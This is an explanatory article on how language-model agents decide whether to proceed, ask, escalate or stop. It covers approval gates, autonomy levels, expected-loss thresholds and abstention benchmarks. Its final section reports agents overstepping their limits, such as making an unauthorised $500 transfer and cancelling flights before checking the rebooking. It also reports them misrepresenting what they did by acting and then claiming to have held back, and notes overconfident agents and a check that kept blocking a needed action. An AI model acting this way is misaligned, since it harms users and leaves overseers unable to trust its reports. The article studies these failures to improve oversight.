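# Workflow decisions by language-model agents: proceeding, accepting work and requesting revision without human sign-off

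## What does an agent decide when it proceeds, accepts work or asks for revision?

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses its own next steps. Organisations use such agents to fix software, edit spreadsheets, answer customers and process invoices. A workflow is the sequence of steps that models, programs and people take to turn a request into a finished result. An artifact is a piece of work that passes between those steps, such as a code change, a report or a plan. At several points in a workflow, a person or a model must decide whether the next action should go ahead, whether an artifact is good enough, and whether it has to go back to its author. When a model decides, the result sometimes takes effect before any person has looked at it.

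### Branches in code and branches left to the model

Many programs call a language model without letting it decide what happens next. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow code paths that a developer wrote in advance, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Real systems mix the two, so a broader sense of "workflow" that covers both is more useful. A developer may fix the order of the stages and the checkpoints between them but leave the model free within each stage. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares this to an assembly line with a skilled worker at every station. A fully autonomous agent chooses its tools, the order of its steps and when to stop.

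A model can influence which path a workflow takes even when every branch is written in code. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of the automation platform n8n, describes a workflow that reads invoices users upload through the chat service Slack. The model only extracts fields such as the vendor and the amount due, but later steps use those fields to route the invoice and update a database, so a misread amount can send the invoice down the wrong path. In ambiguous cases, the workflow posts a message to Slack and waits for a person.

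*Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of automation at the company Imprint, describes moving a decision from a model to code. Staff shared pull requests (proposed code changes posted for review before being merged into the main code) in a chat channel, and the engineer wanted the merged ones marked automatically. A model was instructed to fetch the last ten messages, extract the links, check the status of each change and add a "merged" emoji to those that had merged. This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that had not been merged, and then no one looked at them. The engineer replaced it with a Python script that has the same tools and calls a model only where the script's author wants one. The post gives no error rate, but a line of code can check whether a pull request has merged, so leaving that to a model's discretion had no benefit.

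### The decisions and how they take effect

When an agent proceeds, it decides to carry out the next action rather than ask, stop or decline. When it accepts work, it decides that an artifact may move to the next step or go into use. When it requests revision, it sends the artifact back to its author to change and gives reasons. An agent may also stop, or escalate by passing the decision to a person or a stronger model. An agent abstains when it declines or asks instead of acting because the action would be wrong or unjustified.

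Proceeding and accepting are easy to confuse because both let the work continue. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a list of ten workflow decisions. For "information sufficiency", the agent decides whether the evidence in hand supports the next operation, and for "result verification", it decides whether existing output meets the requirements. The list also includes how to recover from a failure (retry, change strategy or make a new plan) and whether to continue, terminate or escalate.

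Accepting an artifact does not finish the task either. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, write this down formally for a system in which several expert agents take turns. After step $t$ the program supplies a set of legal actions

$$\mathcal{A}_t \subseteq \mathcal{E} \cup \{\text{STOP}\},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the pool of experts who could go next and STOP ends the task. At a review point the choice is instead $d_t \in \{\text{pass}, \text{escalate}\}$, and a pass only releases the artifact to the rest of the workflow. If the rules leave STOP out of $\mathcal{A}_t$, the model cannot end the task at that point, however complete the work looks.

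Jev, the model in both titles, is a lightweight decision model that returns choices, scores or probabilities but doesn't write prose. Its output is enough to pass an artifact, but a revision request also needs feedback that the author can act on. Wang and colleagues therefore send every artifact that Jev flags to a generative model, which either accepts it despite the flag or writes the corrections.

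A revision request can correct an output or damage it. In one spreadsheet task that Wu and colleagues traced, Jev rejected a cell containing an unevaluated formula, and the working model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, then wrote the concrete value the task required. In another, GPT-6.1 Sol had deliberately left certain cells blank. Jev rejected the output, and Sol filled the cells with the word "Keep", which made a correct answer wrong. This was a false rejection, which stops work that should have gone through. The opposite error, a false acceptance, lets through work or an action that should have been stopped. Over all 280 spreadsheet tasks, the added check raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered Sol's from 87.9% to 81.1%. Refusing to proceed can also keep an agent from finishing a task. In a simulated household task, an agent stood at the right desk with the alarm clock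 in plain view, but a separate check on picking things up repeatedly declined to take it, and the agent carried on with other actions until it ran out of steps.

Whether an agent proceeds, accepts work or asks for revision, the model chooses the action and a program carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process for Claude. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model returns a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, and a program runs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool request. Anthropic also advises developers to use a tool call for any decision they would otherwise extract from the model's prose with pattern-matching code. However, the list restricts what the model can do only if the tools are narrow, because a single tool that runs shell commands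 allows almost anything a computer can do.

An agent "decides" when the model's output selects one of several options and a program acts on the selection. A log can record the options, the selection and the action, whatever does or does not go on inside the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "plan" in a similar way in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They mean that the model produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and they do not imply human-like cognition.

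### One bug fix, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop crashes when a customer applies a discount code to an empty basket. A maintainer, one of the people in charge of the code, asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent reproduces the crash, writes a change and opens a pull request. A second agent reviews the change, finds that it stops the crash by discarding the discount code, so a customer who then adds goods pays full price, and requests a revision. The coding agent rewrites the change to keep the code attached to the basket. The reviewing agent approves it, the automated tests pass and the change is merged into the main branch.

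| Decision point | Options | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on the task | start, ask for details, decline | the maintainer, the coding agent |
| Each edit or command | run it, ask, stop | the coding agent, a separate approver, a rule in code |
| Submitting the change | submit, keep working, report failure | the coding agent, a test suite acting as a gate |
| First review | accept, request revision, escalate | the reviewing agent, a person |
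| Answering the review | revise, dispute the finding, escalate | the coding agent, the maintainer |
| Second review | accept, request another revision, stop | the reviewing agent, a person, a limit on rounds in code |
| Merging | merge, hold back | a person, an agent with merge rights, a program that applies a rule |

A reviewer in this table is a model or person that judges an artifact. An approver is a model or person that judges whether a proposed action may run.

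Commercial products already cover most of the table. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a reviewer can choose Comment, Approve or Request changes. GitHub (2026) announced in August that its AI reviewer, Copilot, can now automatically review pull requests that bots wrote. According to GitHub's documentation, a button on a Copilot comment hands the problem to a coding agent, but the new version of the change gets another review only if someone requests one or has configured it. The decision in the last row may involve no new judgement by anyone. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a feature called auto-merge, which a person with write permission can switch on so that the platform merges the change as soon as the required reviews and checks pass. One team at OpenAI made "no manually-written code" its philosophy. *Harness Engineering*, an outside summary of that team's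 account, describes a single prompt that lets an agent reproduce a bug, fix it, open the pull request, work through the iterations and merge, with people called in only for judgement calls.

The table does not show whether an agent has binding authority, which is the power to make a decision take effect rather than only recommend it. Under the rules in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review states whether the change looks ready to approve, but by default that assessment does not count towards the merge. An administrator can allow Copilot to submit a real approval, for all files or only for certain paths, which then counts towards the number the repository requires. The approval lapses if anyone pushes new code. If the repository requires one approval and auto-merge is on, Copilot's approval can be the last requirement met before the change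 merges. The setting gives Copilot's assessment this effect even if the model judges the code exactly as it did before. A sign-off is a person's approval that is required before a step takes effect.

A refusal can also be binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) defines a binding workflow state as an established condition that restricts the admissible actions until someone resolves it. A proper blocker specifies a prerequisite, a responsible authority, a condition for stopping and a fallback. In the bug fix, the blocker might be that nobody may merge until the discount code handles an empty basket and the reviewer confirms this, and that otherwise the agent should ask the maintainer. If the next agent is told only that the reviewer "raised discount codes", it knows the topic but not that merging is prohibited.

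### Ability, permission and responsibility

The reviewing agent in the example showed good judgement when it caught a real error. That is a reason to give it permission to merge, but the agent is not authorised to merge until that permission is granted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates what an agent can do, the role its instructions assign to it, and its authority to act. For example, an agent with the role of research analyst may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker, and may even have the tool to send it, without having the authority to place orders.

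A rule can also withhold permission to approve work from someone who is a good judge of it. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change, so another reviewer has to approve it. The person who reported the discount bug may be the best judge of whether it is gone, but the rule is there to involve a second person.

A person who lets an agent act remains responsible for what it does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agents' digital identities, defines ownership as the tie between an agent and the human responsible for it, and delegation as a temporary right to act. If Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, its right to trade expires at the second time, but she still has to answer for what it bought. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating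 differs from merely dividing a task into parts because it assigns authority and responsibility, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. They worry about long chains in which each agent passes work to the next and complies with any request that breaks no hard rule. A small misunderstanding at the start can then pass down the whole chain without anyone questioning it.

### Five levels of autonomy

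On one influential view, it is up to developers how many of the decisions in the table to hand over to an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work and the agent helps on request. The maintainer hunts for the bug and asks for a suggested line of code.
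2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and both do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any moment.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and comes to the user for preferences and expertise. It might ask whether an empty basket should keep its discount code, which would have saved a round of revision.
4. **Approver.** The user hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. The merge would be one.
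5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

To show that capability does not determine an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, handling the same research request at all five levels. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background. They call the second agent low in "agency", meaning the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which grows with the tools available.

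The argument holds for any decision that a program can gate, because a developer can block a merge however capable the model is. It is weaker where the gate depends on the agent's own judgement. An agent at the fourth level has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which Feng and colleagues list among their open problems. If an agent is told to ask before doing anything important, it still has to decide what is important, and how well it does so depends on its capability.

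The "user" on this scale is whoever issued the request, which can be another AI agent, so a level-four agent may have an approver even though no human is involved in the decision. Each level also describes the agent as a whole, but the need for approval can differ by action. The agent in the bug fix, for example, could be free to edit files but still need approval to merge.

### Reading autonomy from the code

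If autonomy is a design choice, signs of it should appear in the orchestration code, the program that runs the model and routes its inputs and outputs. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to score autonomy from this code without running the agent, which is cheaper and avoids accidents during testing. They rated applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions open to the agent and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the code orchestrates the agents' interactions, whether a human is in the loop, and how far people can observe the system.

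Specific settings in the code determine most of the ratings. For example, AutoGen's human-input parameter can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never", and "never" earns the higher autonomy rating. Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the higher rating for actions, generally because they could execute arbitrary code, and seven got it for never consulting the user. Most developers had kept the framework's defaults, which suggests that whoever sets the defaults has considerable influence over how much oversight agents get.

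The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). Agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers add custom tools that don't appear in the framework's settings. The sample was also small, at ten applications. Even a clear setting can mislead. An AutoGen agent set to "always" seeks human input after every step, but if its developer has also configured an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions the approval covers.

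The n8n study has a similar limit. Workflow files show where a model's output leads to an outside action and where a person can intervene, but they cannot prove that the model makes independent decisions on real inputs. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses the interaction between user and agent, and propose a test with a user on standby. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. The user then becomes more involved each round until the agent passes a set threshold, and the least involvement needed to pass determines the agent's level. This fits poorly with their own definition, because a weak agent that its developers let run unattended would fail the first round and get a lower level, even though nobody had given it less freedom.

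## How should an agent choose between going ahead, asking and stopping?

An agent that has permission to act can still ask someone first or leave the action undone. The best choice depends on how likely the action is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes this choice for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on that probability and on the benefits and harms of acting.

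### The expected-loss rule

Suppose that acting rightly gains $G$, acting wrongly loses $L$, and asking costs $c$ but then secures the right action. Stopping gains and loses nothing. If the agent is right with probability $p$, going ahead is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average and asking is worth $G-c$. Going ahead is at least as good as asking when

$$pG-(1-p)L \ge G-c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge 1-\frac{c}{G+L}.$$

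$G+L$ is the difference in value between a right action and a wrong one. Asking is worthwhile when the probability of error times $G+L$ exceeds $c$.

The coding agent in the discount-code example is unsure whether an empty basket should keep its code. Let $G=10$ and $c=2$. If a wrong guess only means some rework, with $L=10$, the threshold is $1-2/20=0.90$. If it means overcharging customers for a weekend, with $L=90$, the threshold is $1-2/100=0.98$. An agent that is 95% sure should go ahead in the first case and ask in the second.

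*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold from costs alone. The threshold is $1-c_\ell/c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of the human labour an escalation takes and $c_w$ is the cost of an error, which corresponds to $G+L$. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure.

Under these assumptions, asking is always better than stopping as long as $c$ is smaller than $G$. If nobody can answer, or $c$ is larger than $G$, the agent has to choose between going ahead and stopping. It should then go ahead only if $p$ exceeds $L/(G+L)$, which is 0.50 in the rework case and 0.90 in the overcharging case.

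Stopping can also be best when the person can only approve or veto. A veto prevents the loss but doesn't supply the right action, so asking is worth only $pG-c$. In the rework case, the agent should stop if $p$ is below 0.20, ask if it is between 0.20 and 0.80, and go ahead if it is higher. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar scheme in medicine. The doctor neither tests nor treats if a disease is improbable enough, treats without testing if it is probable enough, and tests only in between.

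### Unreliable answers and overconfident agents

The rule assumes that the person's answer is right. If it is right only with probability $q$, the threshold for going ahead rather than asking falls to $q-c/(G+L)$. With $q=0.9$, that is 0.80 in the rework case. High stakes justify asking only if the person is reliable enough. In the overcharging case, asking at the same $q$ is worth $9-9-2=-2$, which is worse than stopping, so the agent should stop unless it is at least 90% sure.

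Many answers also settle only part of the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, handle this by having the model estimate how much each possible answer would improve its choice. Let $V(b)$ be the value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ its beliefs after hearing answer $y$. The agent asks only if

$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y)-V(b) > c.$$

An agent gains nothing by asking a question whose answer wouldn't change its action, however unsure it is. Dong and colleagues tested a method based on this idea on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best tuned alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing, because the model had overestimated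 the value of its questions.

The most important assumption is that $p$ is calibrated, meaning that the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if every estimate is too high by $\mu$, the agent behaves as if its threshold were lower by $\mu$. If the agent overestimates by 0.20, in the rework case it goes ahead when its true chance of being right is only 0.70, and earns 4 on average instead of the 8 it would have earned by asking. In the overcharging case it goes ahead at 0.78 and loses 12 on average, so the same bias lowers its average payoff by five times as much.

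Real gaps have been larger. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability that finished code changes were correct on 100 difficult software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, then a recent model, estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of the changes worked. Suppose asking reduces the payoff by 6 and $G$ and $L$ are both 10, so the threshold is 0.70. An agent that estimates 73% goes ahead and expects a payoff of 4.6. If the true success rate is 35%, its expected payoff is actually −3, while asking would have given 4.

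A statistical correction can remove the average bias in an agent's estimates of success. Kaddour and colleagues found that one such correction cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01. However, the original estimates barely separated working changes from failed ones. A working change got the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A corrected agent would therefore report about 35% for almost every task and make the same choice almost every time. To know when to ask, an agent needs calibrated estimates that also differ between the tasks it will complete and those it will fail.

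### Deciding again at every step

The basic rule covers a single decision, but an agent can notice partway through a task that the work is going badly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, calls handing the task over at that point "self-escalation". In that paper's setup, a small "junior" model works through up to $T$ steps and can pass the task to a stronger "senior" model at any of them. The reasoning would be similar if the help came from a person.

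After each step, the system updates a running belief $B_t$, the probability that the junior's finished answer will be right. The evidence $e_t$ might be how evenly the model's probability is spread over possible next words. Shaikh doesn't treat low uncertainty as success, because a model can be confidently wrong. Instead, the system learns from past runs with known results how much more common each signal is in successes than in failures. If the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, the update is a sum:

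$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t}=\log\frac{B_0}{1-B_0}+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\log\frac{f_1(e_s)}{f_0(e_s)},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the frequencies of a signal in successful and failed runs.

Let $D$ be the cost of a wrong final answer, $c$ the cost of escalating, $k$ the cost of each further step and $q$ the senior's chance of being right. The simplest policy compares escalating now with finishing the task alone. It escalates when

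$$B_t < q-\frac{c}{D}+\frac{(T-t)k}{D}.$$

This is the basic rule with a fallible helper, plus a term for the work still to be paid for if the junior carries on. Shaikh calls it the myopic threshold, because it ignores the chance to decide again later. The optimal-stopping policy includes that chance. It works backwards from the last step to find the lowest expected cost from each point:

$$V_t(b)=\min\{\,c+(1-q)D,\;\; k+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1})\mid B_t=b]\,\}.$$

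The first term is the cost of escalating now, and the second is the cost of taking one more step and then choosing again.

The myopic and optimal thresholds can be far apart. In Shaikh's simulation, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for escalating and 0.002 for each of 40 steps, and the senior is right 90% of the time. The myopic threshold starts at 0.828, and the junior succeeds only 60% of the time, so under that threshold most tasks go to the senior almost immediately. The optimal threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the run and jumps to 0.75 at the last step. It is worth waiting until no more evidence can arrive, because another step adds little penalty and may show whether the junior is on track. If the penalty per step were 0.02 instead, waiting would be harder to justify, and the optimal threshold would be close to 1 for the first 20 steps.

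Across 40,000 simulated tasks, the optimal-stopping policy got 96.0% right and escalated 40%. The myopic policy got 93.4% right, escalated 68% and cost more. A tuned constant threshold reached 95.8% at the same cost as the optimal policy, so most of the benefit came from tracking the belief and little from the elaborate schedule. The optimal policy was also more accurate than the senior alone (90.1%), which Shaikh attributes to the unrealistic assumption that the simulated senior does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

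Shaikh also proves that, at the myopic threshold, the extra loss from using a wrong belief is at most $D$ times the average error in that belief. Failures that look like successes are the damaging cases, because they raise the belief when it should fall, and no threshold can catch them. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help.

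Shaikh's only test on real models used two small coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters as the junior and with 7 billion as the senior, on 257 short programming tasks. The junior solved 62.3% and the senior 80.9%. The senior could solve 54 of the junior's 97 failures, so even perfect escalation would have reached only 83.3%. Handing over mid-run reached about 75% accuracy and generated 30.2% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than letting the junior finish before deciding whether to escalate. That count weights both models' tokens equally, although the larger model uses more computation per token, so the saving in computation is probably smaller. The test used a constant threshold, so the optimal-stopping schedule was tested only in simulation.

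Whether the method would work for agents on long tasks depends on what the running belief can detect. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent to state at each step its chance of eventually completing a simulated household task. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had much more trouble telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. If that is typical, an agent could get most of the benefit by deciding at the start whether to ask. Kaddour and colleagues found a related problem in larger models. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, but by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. An agent that escalated whenever this raw confidence dropped below a fixed threshold would escalate more and more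 runs as they went on, whether or not they were failing.

### Several agents and one person

When one person oversees several agents, each agent's question also delays the others, so the burden of asking isn't fixed. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person whose agents each have one task and lack one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes delays, searches, notifications and answers.

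Searching first can spare the person a question, but each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. If they hold it with probability $r$, and a search finds it with probability $\alpha$ when it is there, then after $k$ failures the next search succeeds with probability

$$\frac{r\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-r+r(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $r=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the chance that a search succeeds falls from 30% for the first search to about 2% for the sixth. In one worked example with these values, an agent with nothing else to do and a question already waiting should keep searching until five searches have failed. Whether it should search before asking depends on how much the notification disturbs the person. If a notification is no more than 1.5 times as bad as one period's delay, the agent should ask at once. If it is 8 times as bad, the agent should ask only after three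 failed searches.

It can be better for an agent to ask earlier when it has other work to do. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits, so it may as well search for the answer. An agent that still has supplier prices to compare can ask now and compare them while the person answers, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of other work raises the probability that the person will have to answer, from 0.50 to 0.75.

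Letting agents withdraw questions has a similar effect. An agent loses less by asking early if it can keep searching and cancel the question when it finds the answer. In the same example, this option lowers the total expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but again raises the chance of a human answer from 0.50 to 0.75. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that agents are using a person's time well.

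The best order for the queue depends on all the tasks in it. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches. If the queue also has task C, which only the person can resolve, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. The person should then answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free to take C next. No priority score computed from each task separately can produce both orders.

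Wang and colleagues propose estimating this congestion by calculating, for each pair of tasks, how much higher their combined cost is when they share a person than when each has its own. If the person is available half the time and two agents can only wait, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits two extra periods, so sharing adds a cost of 2. A controller sums these added costs when it decides which agents should search and which should ask. Over 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum. Its cost was 18–31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. It was only 1.1% lower on average than that of a policy that planned each task well but ignored congestion, although the difference grew in larger simulations, reaching 12.1% with 48 tasks.

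In another experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose suppliers under these policies. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, pricing congestion saved an average of 11.2% compared with ignoring it, but results varied widely across the ten groups of tasks. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

The agents in this model never go ahead on a guess when they lack information. If they could, the basic rule suggests that a long queue for the person's attention would justify settling more of the minor questions without asking, but few more of the serious ones. If the queue raises the cost of asking from 2 to 4, the threshold for going ahead falls from 0.90 to 0.80 when $L=10$, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when $L=90$.

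### When nobody knows the stakes

The main objection to this approach is that agents rarely know $G$, $L$ or $p$. The stakes are hard to determine even in a well-studied medical decision, such as whether to treat suspected tuberculosis. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations from the harms and benefits of treatment imply that doctors should treat once the probability of disease exceeds about 2–3%, but most physicians say they would want 20–50%. The physicians' estimates of the individual risks were close to the published ones, so the gap seems to arise when they combine them. One possible reason is that they count a death caused by needless treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease, since people who agree on the facts can still disagree about $L$.

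One reply is that rough classes of action may be enough, as they already are for doctors in clear cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. The arithmetic supports this at the extremes. With $G=10$ and $c=2$, the threshold for going ahead is 0.996 if $L$ is 500 and 0.998 if $L$ is 1,000. No current agent can estimate its own reliability that finely, so it should ask in both cases. If an action takes seconds to undo, $G+L$ can be smaller than $c$, and asking is never worth it. Between these extremes the exact stakes matter. With the same $G$ and $c$, an agent that is 95% sure should go ahead if $L$ is 10 but ask if $L$ is 90.

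Several recent schemes sort actions by how easy they are to reverse. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) has four tiers: reading, small reversible changes such as saving an email draft, changes outsiders can see such as sending the email, and destructive actions such as permanently deleting a file. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes. It counts opening a pull request as reversible, merging code as semi-reversible, and moving funds or deploying to production as irreversible.

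*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) compared ways of deciding which actions to check, in a simulation that gave every method the same computing budget. When the system ranked actions by uncertainty and concentrated on those most likely to be wrong, 14.75% of runs had a harmful side effect. When it ranked them by the severity of their consequences, the figure was 4.38%. Ranking by likelihood of error times severity gave 5.82% and the lowest total harm of the three. A rough idea of the stakes was therefore more useful for preventing serious harm than a good estimate of $p$. But ranking by severity sent 13.8% of actions to a person, twice as many as ranking by uncertainty. The simulation also assumed that human approval removes 96% of errors, so the advantage would be smaller with a less attentive approver.

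Assigning the classes also takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for effects such as disclosing something to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of Sufi's 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. The right class can depend on the situation as well as the tool. Restoring a saved copy of a file undoes an agent's edit, but it also erases anything a colleague has added since. A reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it.

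Classes also provide no information about $p$. A gate that requires approval for every action above a certain class will interrupt an agent even when it is almost certainly right. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, through a gate that requires approval for anything above R1. The gate would have required approval 1,904 times. Classes can stand in for $L$ at the extremes, but for actions in the middle, the agent still needs a tested estimate of how often it is right.

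An agent that can't judge the stakes can sometimes lower them. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user choose. Similarly, an agent can save a draft instead of sending an email, or open a pull request instead of merging. The smaller step has a lower $L$, so the agent needs less certainty to take it, and the person who receives the draft can correct it before it does any harm.

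## How well do current agents know when not to proceed?

The expected-loss rule is useful only if an agent notices that something is wrong, such as a missing detail in a request, two records that disagree, or a tool that has stopped working. Researchers test this by giving an agent tasks that it should decline or ask about. An agent that refuses everything would get full marks on a test with only such tasks, so several recent tests also include tasks that the agent should complete.

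### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

For *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 42 simulated environments and 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail of the request, the stored data or the available tools. The agent should carry out the first task, but it should decline the second or ask about it, because the changed detail makes acting wrong, harmful or unjustified. In one of these second tasks, a user wants a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law, but the file's metadata gives the version as 2024 and a registry gives it as 2025.

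An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, acting on the first and refusing the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that ignored the content and acted with probability $a$ would pass $a(1-a)$ of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

The changed detail is one of eight kinds of trigger. The table shows the share of pairs that the two best models passed for each kind.

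| Trigger | When the agent can notice it | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | before using tools | 69.4% | 55.3% |
| Ambiguous action | before using tools | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Conflicting constraints | before using tools | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| High stakes | before using tools | 53.3% | 48.1% |
| Insufficient tools | before using tools | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Tool failure | during the work | 49.2% | 66.3% |
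| Conflicting evidence | during the work | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Emerging risk | during the work | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| Average | | 59.5% | 59.4% |

The other models were GPT-4o, five versions of GPT-5 (from the original to GPT-5.5), Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and six open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5). Thirteen of the 17 models passed fewer than half of the pairs, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those they should have declined or queried.

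The two top models had the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the first kind right and 65.4% of the second, while Opus 4.7 got 76.5% and 79.0%. If wrong actions do much more harm than needless questions, Opus 4.7 is the better choice.

Being able to do a task doesn't ensure that an agent will hold back when it should. Liu and colleagues tested models on pairs of tasks, where the first required action and the second required abstaining. On pairs where a model handled the first task correctly, the median model still failed to abstain on 41% of the second tasks. Liu and colleagues also conclude that knowing when to abstain is largely independent of general task ability. Within each model, passing one task in a pair was almost unrelated to passing the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models got better at abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek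 series got better at acting and worse at abstaining. This second conclusion is less certain because ability was measured by whether the agent took the required actions, not by how well it did the whole task. A model that is readier to act will do better on the first task and worse on the second, whatever its skill.

Most models recognised a missing tool much more easily than a contradiction. On average, they passed 67% of pairs when the tools were insufficient but 28% when the evidence conflicted. When the reason not to proceed appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. The models were about as careful with tasks that would change something as with requests for information. When they should have held back, they declined or asked in 63.0% of the first kind of case and 62.0% of the second.

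### Acting first and declining afterwards

A careful agent asked to cancel a user's flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure would check the next flight before cancelling anything. Liu and colleagues saw current models cancel first, find no suitable seat and then report that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user without a flight. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

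Liu and colleagues use the term "post-hoc abstention" for cases in which an agent takes the action and then claims to have held back. This happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have abstained. It was more common for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of their runs on tasks that change something. Both models made an unauthorised $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing.

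A judge that reads only the final message would count these runs as successes. Liu and colleagues therefore combine GPT-5.4's judgement of the message with a program that checks whether the agent took the critical action. The combination caught 98 of the 115 cases. The other 17 were requests for information, which had no critical action to check. Checking only for harm would also mislead. In one task, three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

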